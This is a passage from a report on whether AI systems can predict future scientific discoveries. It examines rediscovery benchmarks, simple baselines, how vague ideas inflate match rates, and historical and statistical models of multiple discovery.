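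When Artiles and colleagues gave moderate weight to avoiding existing authors, total hits fell to 453, but hits on new combinations rose from 29 to 40. A heavier weight left only 31 hits, 16 of them on new combinations. The setting they chose for generating proposals moves even further from existing authors, but human raters gave its ideas the same average mark as those of Claude Opus 4.7. This is weak evidence of quality, because the raters saw only ten ideas from each source and marked random combinations almost as highly. The change in hits is firmer evidence, and it shows that the setting with the best overall score did not find the most new combinations.

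### When the prediction becomes advice

Developers often hope that systems that predict research will later recommend it. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2025, revised 2026), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raises four concerns about moving from prediction to recommendation.

Predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a system predicts that researchers will pursue ten topics, and they would have pursued three of them anyway. If funders and students trust the list, researchers may pursue eight. The system's accuracy would then rise from 0.3 to 0.8, although it has no new information about the subject. Publishing the list could also lower its accuracy, if researchers avoid the listed topics to escape competition.

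Rediscovery tests on old papers do not have this problem, because the researchers never saw the predictions. For the same reason, a good score does not show what happens when scientists follow a system's advice. Khosrowi distinguishes several possible effects. A system might speed up discoveries that were coming anyway, open up good projects that people would have missed, or steer people away from bad ones. It might also draw them into poor projects or crowd out good ones they would otherwise have pursued. Success at predicting past research is mainly evidence about whether a system can speed up discoveries that were already coming.

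Once a prediction system is in wide use, nobody can observe what the field would have done without it. Keeping its predictions sealed until the papers appear would make the test fair again, but researchers could not use the predictions in the meantime. Khosrowi suggests simulations and experiments that compare research done with and without such systems.

His second concern is that it is often unclear what a system has learned to predict. A paper may combine two ideas because they fit, or because the combination has funding and the right people know each other. He warns of a "naturalistic fallacy trap", in which developers show that a project is likely to happen and then recommend it as good. The same warning applies to alien hypotheses, because an idea is not worth pursuing just because nobody will pursue it.

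Khosrowi also doubts that these systems can suggest new ways of thinking about a subject rather than just combine familiar ideas. If many laboratories rely on the same few systems, their research may become more alike. This worry fits wider evidence that science is narrowing.

The last concern is about values. Which diseases or risks deserve attention depends on what people need, and publication records are a poor guide to those needs. People also can't just set the goals at the start and leave the rest to a machine, because researchers often work out what matters as they go. Work on algorithmic bias, for example, raised questions about fairness that changed what researchers studied.

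One objection is that human scientists also follow fashion and funding. Khosrowi replies that automation repeats the same bias on a much larger scale, though he adds that a bias in software is often easier to correct. His case is mostly conceptual, and he offers no measurements of how far such systems' predictions have already changed research. He also acknowledges that scientists' wide adoption of these systems is still uncertain.

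### What a published idea has going for it

Defenders of rediscovery tests have two replies. The first is that if publication selects for promising ideas, as the insight view assumes, then predicting which ideas get published should involve some sense of which ideas are good.

The best evidence that predicting what a field will study can overlap with predicting what is true comes from Tshitoyan and colleagues. They took the ten highest-ranked predictions that had never been studied as thermoelectrics but already had a computed power factor. The average was 40.8 units, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics, and the program had seen none of these calculations. The same kind of ranking that anticipated what scientists would study also found materials that calculations suggest are good thermoelectrics. The sample is only ten materials, and the values are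 computed, not measured.

The second reply is that expert attention carries information about where results lie. Scientists know about failed experiments and awkward materials that never appear in print, and their choices may reveal some of this knowledge. Sourati and Evans found that the author network helped most when a subject had little literature, which is where unpublished knowledge should matter most. But the network helped to predict publication, so the improvement could equally come from knowing the researchers' habits.

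The alien hypotheses suggest that expert attention is a useful but incomplete guide to which ideas are promising. If attention followed promise closely, ideas far from the experts would have had lower theoretical scores, but for moderate values of β they did not. Both replies give good reason to think that Generator A's six hits are better than random ideas. Neither reply changes the result for Generator B, whose five good ideas still count as failures under the test.

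## The reply that human discovery is mostly a matter of next steps too

The third position is that insight and extrapolation, which this report has so far treated as different abilities, differ only in degree. If most human research also takes a short step from what is known, as the answerability paper did, then finding only the next step is ordinary science and doesn't distinguish the machine from a human scientist.

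The reply holds only if human discoveries mostly lie close to earlier work. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) offers some direct evidence. It uses the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier papers it built on. Among the 2% of journal articles with the highest scores, an article and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. So even work that displaces its predecessors usually stays in their field, but a field such as molecular biology is large, and two papers in it can be many steps apart.

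Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from multiple discovery. If several people who are not in contact reach the same finding at about the same time, it was probably within reach of anyone who knew the field.

### Findings with several discoverers

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist and do not depend on a single inventor. They also thought nobody could know these inventions in advance. If they were right, even an inevitable finding could be hard to predict.

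Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a finding with only one discoverer is an exception, and the usual explanation is that rivals were working towards it when somebody else got there first. Merton argued that scientists' concern for priority suggests that they expect competition, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of his more plausible arguments. However, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a lone discoverer's rivals gave up.

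Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery and Ogburn and Thomas collected 148, but these lists can't show how common multiples are without a count of the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, found that independent teams had worked on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases.

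Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, introduced an automated search for multiples. Clancy explains that the method looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that they treat the two as one idea. Bikard's 2020 study lists 10,927 pairs from PubMed, a database of some 29 million biomedical papers. The pairs include fewer than 0.1% of those papers, but the search misses any pair with too few citations or too few later papers available in full, so it is more useful for studying multiples than for estimating how common they are.

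A rate of 2% to 3% is well below what Merton's hypothesis seems to imply. Clancy calculates that if a finding had that chance of being independently discovered each year, and the original paper had never existed, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody would make the discovery in the next 20 years. If the annual chance were 10%, which Clancy suggests might hold for important work, that figure would fall to 12%.

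Important problems attract more competing researchers. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers were also cited more, 26 times over five years compared with 17 for other proteins. The famous cases on the old lists are therefore a poor guide to the average paper.

Multiple discovery is a sign that a finding was within reach, but its rarity is only weak evidence that scientists take large steps. A field with far more adjacent ideas than papers could consist entirely of next steps and still produce few duplicates.

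### Why many multiples do not prove inevitability

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offers a different explanation of multiples in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list summarising his own papers. In 1978 he reported that a simple chance model, the Poisson distribution, could predict almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per case on the old lists.

The model starts with all the discoveries that a field could make in some period. Each one has an average of λ independent discoverers, and one person's success does not affect anyone else's chances. The probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is then

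P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance that nobody makes it is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one person does is λe^(−λ). The averages below are illustrations, not Simonton's estimates.

| Average number of discoverers (λ) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Several people make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
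|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 94.4% | 95.3% |

If possible discoveries had an average of one discoverer each, about 42% of those in the history books would have more than one. The field would still have missed 37% of what it could have found, even though a historian might take the 42% as strong evidence that discoveries are inevitable. To miss only 1%, the field would need an average of 4.6 discoverers, and then fewer than one in 20 of the discoveries it made would have a single discoverer. Simonton himself concluded that many possible discoveries fail entirely and that scientific advance is largely indeterminate.

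The missed discoveries are inferred from the model, since no historian can count them. The model also assumes that researchers carry on whatever others publish, but real researchers often drop a project when somebody else finishes it. Some discoveries that seem to have been made only once must therefore be ones that other researchers were also pursuing and gave up, as Merton thought.

Periods of isolation help test whether the next steps are fixed, since researchers cannot give up over a result they have never seen. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations to enemy work fell by 85% from their prewar level. The titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year, though they should have stayed similar if the next steps had been fixed. An anecdote from the Cold War suggests the same. Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician, had been stuck on a problem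 for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Li and colleagues dispute the Poisson model itself. In four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and a larger collection they credit to Simonton, they found more discoveries with many discoverers than the model predicts. They take this as support for Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable, but it could equally mean that some discoveries attract more people than others. Suppose that half of the possible discoveries have an average of 0.1 discoverers and the other half 1.9. The overall average is still one, and multiples now make up 60% of the discoveries made. But the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes also rises, from 37% to 53%. Researchers can therefore crowd around popular problems and still miss many discoveries elsewhere, including the good ideas that Generator B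 found and nobody pursued.

### The urn model of novelty

Researchers could also keep finding new things without any insight at all. Tria and colleagues built a model of Kauffman's adjacent possible that does this with coloured balls. It begins with an urn in which every ball has a different colour. The contents of the urn represent what could happen next, and the record of draws represents what did happen. Each round has three steps:

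1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Return it with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour is appearing in the record for the first time, also add ν + 1 balls, each in a colour that the urn has never contained.

Suppose the urn starts with a red, a blue and a green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. The first draw is red. The red ball goes back with two more reds, and because red had not been drawn before, an orange and a purple ball go in as well. The urn now holds seven balls, four of them in colours that nobody has drawn. If the next draw is red again, two more reds go in but no new colours, and the chance of a novelty drops from four in seven to four in nine.

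The second step makes familiar things more common, and the third makes each novelty open the way to others. How fast novelties arrive depends on the balance between the two. Let D be the number of different colours drawn after t rounds. Each first appearance uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so after many rounds about νD balls have undrawn colours, out of roughly (ν + 1)D + ρt in total. The chance that the next draw is new is the first number divided by the second:

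dD/dt ≈ νD / ((ν + 1)D + ρt)

If ρ is larger than ν, the number of colours becomes small compared with the number of rounds, and the right-hand side approaches (ν/ρ)(D/t), so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). In the example the exponent is one half, so four times as many draws yield about twice as many colours. When ν equals ρ, D grows like t/log t, and when ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t.

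Without the third step's triggering, new colours become rare. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* compares the model with an older one, Hoppe's urn, in which new colours appear but do not bring others with them. The number of colours in Hoppe's urn grows only logarithmically, so a hundredfold increase in draws adds a fixed number of colours instead of multiplying them.

Tria and colleagues found the kind of growth the model predicts in the words of books, the songs people play, edits to Wikipedia and tags on web pages, with exponents from 0.45 to 0.78. These are modest novelties, since a song counts as new the first time a listener plays it, even if everyone else already knows it. The study did not test scientific discoveries, so extending its findings to them is an analogy.

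The urn produces novelty indefinitely without any understanding, so critics of rediscovery tests can argue that an AI system's supply of new ideas is no sign of insight. Defenders of the third position can answer that the same is true of a scientific field's steady supply of new papers.

But the urn model explains how many novelties appear, not which ones. Two runs from the same start soon diverge because colours drawn early in a run become more likely to be drawn again. To score well on a rediscovery test, a system needs some information about what the field will find next. The easiest information to get is which colours are already common, and a forecaster who predicted those would do well on repeats and badly on first appearances. Artiles and colleagues tested a ranking by fit alone, and it had the same weakness.

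### Whether multiples are really the same idea

The evidence for the third position is weaker if the multiples on the lists are not the same discovery. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Ogburn and Thomas were "pilloried for imprecision" about what counts as a twin. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn raised a similar doubt about energy conservation, a standard example. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes him as saying that historians see the rapid and disorderly appearance of the parts from which scientists later assembled the theory. Several people had different parts, and the textbook version makes their discoveries look the same.

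Modern measures have the same problem. Li and colleagues count highly disruptive papers as multiples when they share the same most-cited reference. This correctly groups Alonzo Church with Alan Turing, who both built on Kurt Gödel's work in logic, but papers can share a most-cited reference without sharing an idea. The disruption index can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that when one of two such papers cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as if they still relied on older work. A single missing citation can move a paper's score from one end of the scale to the other.

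Whitty suggests looking at individual theorems, where it is easier to check whether two results agree. Some multiples meet this stricter standard. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found what we now call the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that arises when adding up powers of whole numbers. Their books appeared in 1712 and 1713, after both men had died. Historians Whitty cites consider the discoveries independent, and too specific to follow from any general trend in mathematics. This example also counts against the critics of rediscovery tests, because it suggests that two people can make the same discovery without both following a trend.

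*Re-inventing Willis* also counts a rediscovery only when the second person reached the result in the same way. Even under this strict rule, almost every result in the small area of mathematics it covers was found at least twice. In 1955, for example, Herbert Simon described a rich-get-richer process closely related to the urn, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert found it again in 1999. But a 44-year gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a discovery is the next step for everyone at a particular moment.

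### Skill and the discoveries that open the way

A next step can still be hard. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, notes that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If three out of four people succeed, the step was easy, but if only three out of 300 do, success is an achievement. For the same reason, Merton claims that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which he says are still poorly understood. One is that enough capable people are working on the problem.

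Robert Merton thought genius was real even though scientists often make the same discovery independently. In his account, lesser scientists would eventually have made all of a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of them. A genius takes many next steps, often before anyone else. This fits the view that insight is a matter of degree, and it means that one successful match is weak evidence of insight.

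It is still unclear how much of being first is luck. Simonton compared explanations based on genius, chance and the spirit of the age, using data on 789 scientists and inventors and 579 multiples, which are cases where people independently made the same discovery. Chance had the most support, followed by the spirit of the age. Being first also depends partly on skill at getting an experiment or a proof to work, which a rediscovery test doesn't measure.

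The hardest cases for the third position are discoveries that make other discoveries possible. In 1896 two mathematicians independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Whitty regards both proofs as inevitable after Bernhard Riemann set out the plan for them in 1859. Similarly, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between primes in 2013, after three other mathematicians ended an almost 20-year stalemate in 2005. Around 2003, at least three independent proofs of one result in algebra relied on the same long classification from 1987.

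In these cases, the discoveries that several people made independently followed work that, as far as Whitty records, only one person had produced. Riemann's paper and each proof that followed it count as one discovery each, but a system that anticipated the paper would have shown far more insight than one that anticipated the proofs. Whitty chose his examples by hand, and discoveries easily look inevitable in hindsight, so the examples do not establish how often this happens.

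Clancy reaches a related conclusion from the counts. When scientists can see that an idea will matter, many of them pursue it, so it probably has several potential discoverers. The discoveries that could easily have been missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people were looking for them. If much of the value of science comes from these discoveries (people often cite relativity as an example), the average paper is the wrong standard for judging a machine's insight.

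### Measuring a difference in degree

If insight is a matter of degree, there should be some way to say how much of it an idea shows. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, proposes a formula for the creativity of an idea:

c = (1 − p) u (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the idea occurs to the person at the outset, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A more obvious idea, with p = 0.8 and the same u and v, scores 0.08. Both could be a single step from existing work, but the first is four times as creative by this measure.

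The formula needs one change before it can describe research insight in a language model. Simonton defines p by what goes on in the solver's mind, so a model that reliably produced a brilliant idea would have a p near 1 and get almost no credit. A better p would be the chance that someone who only followed the field's visible trends would propose the idea.

With this change, an idea one step from existing work can score highly if trend-followers would have passed it over, whether a person or a machine had it. The third position is right that being adjacent shouldn't count against an idea. But it gives no reason to credit a system with insight for ideas that trend-following would have produced anyway. If many human papers also score low on this scale, we should lower our opinion of those papers rather than raise our opinion of the machine.

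## How much of a score simple baselines and loosely worded ideas explain

Before crediting a system with insight, we need to know how well a method without any would do on the same test. If a program that only copies old papers scores 4 out of 10, a system that scores 5 has added one point of its own, not five. A simple formula gives the share of the remaining distance that the system covers:

skill = (S − B) / (M − B)

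Here S is the system's score, B is the baseline and M is the highest possible score. A skill of 0 means the system did no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 means it was perfect.

The result depends on the baseline B, and researchers often choose a weak one or none at all. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 tasks from studies in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals that presented new deep-learning methods, and had a language model write simple alternatives. The median alternative closed 95.5% of the performance gap between a trivial predictor and the published model, and in 12 studies the alternative did at least as well as the published model. These tasks involved sorting examples into classes or predicting numbers, so the figures do not carry over to research ideas, but they are a good reason to check what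 a simple method would have scored.

### Copying a source paper

PreScience is the most useful rediscovery test for measuring how much of a score simple baselines explain, because Ajith and colleagues included two methods that generate no ideas. One submits a random paper from the same subject category as the target paper. The other submits, unchanged, one of the earlier papers that most influenced the target. The judge scores both on its usual scale of 1 to 10.

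| What the judge received | Score | Skill over a random paper | Skill over a copied reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 1.27 | 0% | – |
| Copy of a key reference | 4.31 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 | 39% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 | 43% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5 agent with literature search | 5.86 | 53% | 27% |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 100% | 100% |

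On a scale where a perfect score is 10, a random paper scores 1.27, a copied reference 4.31, and GPT-5 5.64. GPT-5 therefore covers half the distance from a random paper to a perfect score, but only 23% of the distance from a copied reference. A copied reference contains no new idea, but it gives a hint because the target paper builds on it. That hint accounts for about 70% of GPT-5's lead over a random paper. Two small open models that Ajith and colleagues trained on nearly 45,000 papers from the previous year scored about 4.0, slightly worse than copying.

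The 23% is a rough figure. The judge's worked examples give a typical key reference a 1, but randomly chosen key references scored 4.31, so the judge scores papers closely related to the target higher than those examples suggest. The steps on the scale may also be unequal. An abstract can probably reach 4 by having the right subject, as GPT-4o's did in the answerability case, while reaching 6 or 7 may require part of the central idea. If so, points above the baseline are harder to earn than points below it, and the 23% undervalues them.

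Changing the judge has the opposite effect. On a sample of 1,000 papers, GPT-5's skill over a copied reference was 24% when GPT-5 was the judge and about 10% when Claude Opus 4.5 was. Under Claude Opus 4.5, copies scored 4.05 and GPT-5 scored 4.65. The two judges ranked the systems in much the same order, but switching from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 lowered GPT-5's score by a full point and the copies' score by only a quarter of a point. GPT-5 may give higher scores to its own kind of writing, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.5 also scored lower when it graded itself than when GPT-5 graded it.

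The choice of input papers affects the score as much as anything the model does. When the agent could search all the earlier literature in the dataset, it scored only 0.22 points above plain GPT-5. When GPT-5 instead received the target's whole bibliography, about 35 papers in place of three, its score rose from 5.62 to 6.89. That gain is almost as large as GPT-5's lead over copying. Part of the gain comes from having more to read, but the agent gained far less even though it had far more papers available, because it did not know which ones the target cited.

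Copying a reference is also a weak baseline for extrapolation. A stronger one would combine two references in the most obvious way, such as by applying the method of one to the subject of the other. Ajith and colleagues did not test this, but it should score above 4.31, because the agent's best-known match was close to such a combination. Simple recombination might therefore explain some of the 23% that copying leaves unexplained. GPT-5 also did about equally well on papers that later drew many citations and on papers that drew few, so there is no sign that its skill lies in anticipating the important ones.

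GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so it is 16 months old and a generation behind the current models. *Reconstruction* covers newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro from July 2026. Each model proposed five hypotheses for each of 643 papers. Opus 4.8 did best; on average, 13.3% of its hypotheses matched. A pipeline in which four models reviewed one another's hypotheses and chose the best by tournament reached 36.0%.

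The pipeline's advantage is narrower than it seems, because it found at least one match for 57.1% of the papers, compared with 55.1% for the best single models. It mostly produced more matches on papers where a single model already had one. It also chose from 20 candidates instead of five, and its hypotheses were twice as long. The bigger problem for this question is that *Reconstruction* has no simple baseline. The judges would presumably sometimes accept a copied reference, or an obvious extension of one, as a match. Without knowing how often, we can't say how much of the 13% or the 36% required more than that.

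### What trends alone can predict

Another PreScience task tests how far a field continues in the direction it was already going. Ajith and colleagues used a language model to label each paper with topics from a list of 202, then measured how each topic's share of all papers changed between the year ending in September 2024 and the following year. They tried to predict these changes with simple rules. One rule fits a straight line to a topic's monthly paper counts in the first year and extends it through the second.

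The straight line does fairly well at telling which topics will gain and which will lose. Its predictions correlate with the real changes at 0.52 for single topics and 0.57 for 4,334 pairs of topics, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It does much worse on the size of the changes. The usual measure is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average change)

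On this measure, the line explains 15% of the variation between topics and 19% of the variation between pairs. A rule based on citations had the highest correlation for single topics, 0.61, but its R² was −2.37, which means its errors were much larger than those from predicting the true average change for every topic.

These results only partly support the critics. Straight-line trends do contain information about next year's papers, but even with perfect rescaling, they would explain only 27% of the variation for topics and 32% for pairs (the squares of the correlations). Most of the change in what the field studied did not follow from the previous year's counts. No language model was tested on this task, so we don't know whether one would beat the straight line.

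Trend-following can also produce specific ideas. Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, built a system called ForeSCITE that extrapolates by design. It works in four steps:

1. Convert about three million conclusions from biomedical abstracts, all published by March 2023, into lists of 1,024 numbers, so that similar conclusions have similar lists.
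2. Sort them into 407 subject clusters, and in each cluster find the direction that best separates the oldest conclusions from the newest.
3. Take an existing conclusion and move it further along that direction.
4. Use a language model trained for the purpose to turn the new list of numbers back into a sentence.

One of ForeSCITE's sentences proposed treating synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, with immune cells engineered to carry a receptor called NKG2D. Earlier studies had shown that NKG2D-based treatments worked against two other cancers, and that engineered cells with different targets worked against this one. In June 2026 another team reported that the proposed combination controlled tumors in mice. This match is about as specific as the answerability match, and the system found it by moving a point along a line. However, Chang and colleagues picked the example knowing how it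 turned out. ForeSCITE had generated 1,465 hypotheses about such engineered cells. Two cell biologists reviewed the 240 that GPT-5 rated most novel and judged 37 both new and plausible. The language model that writes the sentences may also contribute some biological knowledge.

### Choosing a fair baseline

How far ForeSCITE beats chance depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Chang and colleagues counted the pairs of biomedical terms in generated hypotheses that had never appeared together before the cutoff date but did in a later conclusion. In the best settings, about 2% of pairs met this test. Random pairs met it 0.00095% of the time, so ForeSCITE looks some 2,000 times better than chance. But when the random selection favors terms that already have many connections in the literature, the success rate rises to 0.689%, and ForeSCITE is only about three times better. Most of its apparent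 success comes from choosing well-studied genes, drugs and diseases.

As with other misses, the remaining 98% of pairs may be untested rather than wrong. ForeSCITE also beat five ways of prompting Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, for hypotheses. Chang and colleagues do not claim that extrapolation beats a full research agent.

The same thing happens when the task is to spot growing topics. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) evaluates a program that picked 20 topics from the biomedical literature in each of six past years. A pick succeeded if the number of papers per year tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Of the 120 picks, 85 succeeded. That is 47 times as many as random picks from all the topics would have produced (1.8), but about three times as many as random picks from the program's own list of eligible candidates would have produced (26.7).

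Which comparison is fairer depends on whether drawing up the list of candidates counts as part of the skill. The choice of baseline affects the skill formula less than it affects the ratios. A perfect forecaster could have made 114 successful picks, so the program's skill is 74% against all topics and 67% against its own candidates. Gracia developed the program with the outcomes already known and has not published how it works, so the 85 successes are weak evidence that it can forecast. The two baselines are still useful for illustrating how a score depends on what it is compared with.

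Gracia also points out that Tshitoyan and colleagues' thermoelectric predictions had an eightfold advantage over random materials, but only a threefold advantage when the random materials had to have a non-zero band gap, a basic electronic property that metals lack. Much of the original advantage came from avoiding materials that no specialist would have considered.

### Ideas loose enough to match

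A system can also raise its score by being vague. The proposal "use feedback to make language models more reliable" could match dozens of papers a month, while a proposal that names the type of feedback, the training method and the kind of error might match one or none. Most rediscovery tests do not measure separately how broad a proposal is, so a high score could come from good foresight or from vague proposals.

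*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark of 624 episodes, one for each combination of 52 machine learning topics and 12 monthly cutoff dates. In each episode, a model is given the topic's earlier papers in some condensed form and proposes five ideas. Software then finds the ten papers closest to each idea among those that appeared over roughly the next four months. GPT-4.1-mini gives each of these papers three marks from 0 to 3, for addressing the same problem, using the same method, and containing what was specific to the idea. A paper matches if the first two marks add up to at least 5 and the third is at least 2. The main score is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas has a match.

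When the models worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, surprisingly did better than GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from 2025. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 94.9% of episodes, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1.

To test whether vagueness was responsible, Li, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the breadth of 832 ideas without being shown any later papers or which model had written each idea. On a scale from 0 (very specific) to 12 (very broad), Qwen2.5-7B's ideas averaged 6.58 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.58. Across all the ideas, 20.5% of the narrowest group had a match, compared with 40.6% of the broadest group. The gap widens when a system has five attempts. If the attempts were independent, match rates of 20.5% and 40.6% per idea would produce at least one match in 68% and 93% of episodes. The real attempts are not independent, but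 these figures are not far from the scores of GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, respectively.

The published results show a similar pattern within each model. The table gives the average breadth of the ideas, then the share of episodes with a match, for each of four ways of presenting the earlier literature.

| What the model saw | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 recent abstracts | 1.08, 48.7% | 3.87, 57.1% | 3.48, 61.5% |
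| 20 relevant earlier papers | 1.87, 69.6% | 5.04, 76.9% | 5.62, 85.4% |
| Notes on older work and recent abstracts | 2.50, 72.9% | 5.60, 86.9% | 5.90, 91.3% |
| One-paragraph summary | 3.58, 75.6% | 6.58, 94.9% | 6.48, 95.4% |

For all three models, broader ideas are associated with more matches. A summary removes detail, and models given less detail seem to write vaguer ideas. But a summary might also help a model identify where the field is going, and the table can't separate the two effects. Scores for a fifth method, based on clusters of papers, are hard to compare because it often produced fewer than five ideas.

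Breadth does not fully explain success. A forecasting system that Li, Tang and colleagues trained produced the broadest ideas, with a score of 7.98, but succeeded in only 54.5% of episodes, possibly because the software that prepared its ideas for the judge removed most of the method description. GPT-4.1 working from a summary produced ideas about as broad as those of Qwen2.5-14B working from recent abstracts, but GPT-4.1 found matches in 75.6% of episodes and Qwen2.5-14B in 61.5%. Because the two models had seen the literature in different forms, this comparison only weakly suggests that GPT-4.1 may be the better forecaster when breadth is equal.

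Li, Tang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a paper must contain exactly what was specific to the idea. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 fell only slightly, from 19.2 points to 16.3. Vagueness may still explain that lead, because the stricter rule measures how fully a paper carries out an idea, and a paper can fully carry out an idea that specifies very little.

For this reason they decline to say how much of the gap comes from breadth. There were too few equally broad ideas from the two models to settle the question by comparing them. The link between breadth and matches could also partly reflect differences between models, topics and ways of presenting the literature. They propose isolating the effect of breadth by writing a broad and a narrow version of the same idea and testing both against the same papers, but they have not yet done this.

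Some of the matches may also not be real. In an earlier run of the benchmark, with a different judge, people rated pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the judge's verdict. On the 30 pairs rated by at least two people, their agreement had a kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted an estimated 46% of the judge's matches. In a previous check, a single expert had accepted 90% after reading the judge's reasons, which suggests that those reasons can persuade people even when the match is poor. The raters had only brief instructions, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a match. These figures come from older outputs and can't be used to correct the current scores, but they are a reason to doubt a success rate of 95%.

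Neither of these models is close to the current state of the art, but newer models do not necessarily score higher on this test. Qwen3.5-9B, the most recent model that Li, Tang and colleagues tested, had the lowest score with the summary, 53.2%, which fell to 5.0% under the stricter rule. They did not rate how broad its ideas were, so the low score may reflect worse forecasting or more specific ideas. Wang and colleagues' Future Alignment Score also keeps the best of ten matches and lacks a separate measure of breadth.

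### Recognizing an answer and forecasting one

If high scores reflected a deep understanding of science, models that reason well about science should also forecast it well. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built a question set called CUSP from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from leading journals and widely read AI papers. They wrote up to four kinds of question about each result, in which the model predicts whether it will be achieved by a certain date, chooses which of several approaches will achieve it, describes how it would go about it, or predicts when the result will appear.

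GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was the strongest of the six models. On results published after its training data ended, it picked the right approach from the list 79.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On the yes-or-no questions it scored 49.1%, no better than chance, and none of the other models scored above 52.6%.

One of the results concerned drugs that act on the body's opioid receptors and strengthen morphine's pain relief without worsening its effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by December 2025 because such a specific finding was unlikely, but researchers did show it. When asked about an altered, false version of the finding, GPT-5.4 answered that researchers would show it. Its reasoning was sensible in both cases, but general plausibility was a poor guide to which of two similar results an experiment would produce.

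Wu, Lu and colleagues compare the models with two trivial rules, and both comparisons make the models look worse than they should. The first rule is to answer "no" every time. It is right for 57.03% of the yes-or-no questions, which beats every model's score, but only because the set contains more altered claims than true ones. The models' scores average their results on the two kinds of claim, and the rule would get 50% on that measure. The second rule predicts the average date of the test's results every time, and it also beats every model. But nobody could know that average in advance, and GPT-5.4's questions covered only the months from its training cutoff in August 2025 to March 2026, so any date in the middle was bound to be close. All the models did have a real bias, though, toward predicting that results would arrive later than they did.

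The gap between the multiple-choice and open questions is more relevant to rediscovery. When the models had to propose their own approach, a judge gave GPT-5.4 only 3.3 out of 10 for alignment but higher marks for feasibility. Wu, Lu and colleagues conclude that models can write workable plans but rarely the plan that scientists followed. However, their scoring instructions describe alignment as how directly a proposal addresses the stated problem, so a low mark may not always mean a different approach. Even so, the pattern resembles the earlier finding that most of the guidance in a proposal comes from the research question. A list of four approaches provides even more guidance, because the model only has to recognize the right one. In a related result from *ForeSci*, a set of 500 forecasting tasks about AI research, agents sometimes cited the relevant evidence but still predicted the wrong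 research topic.

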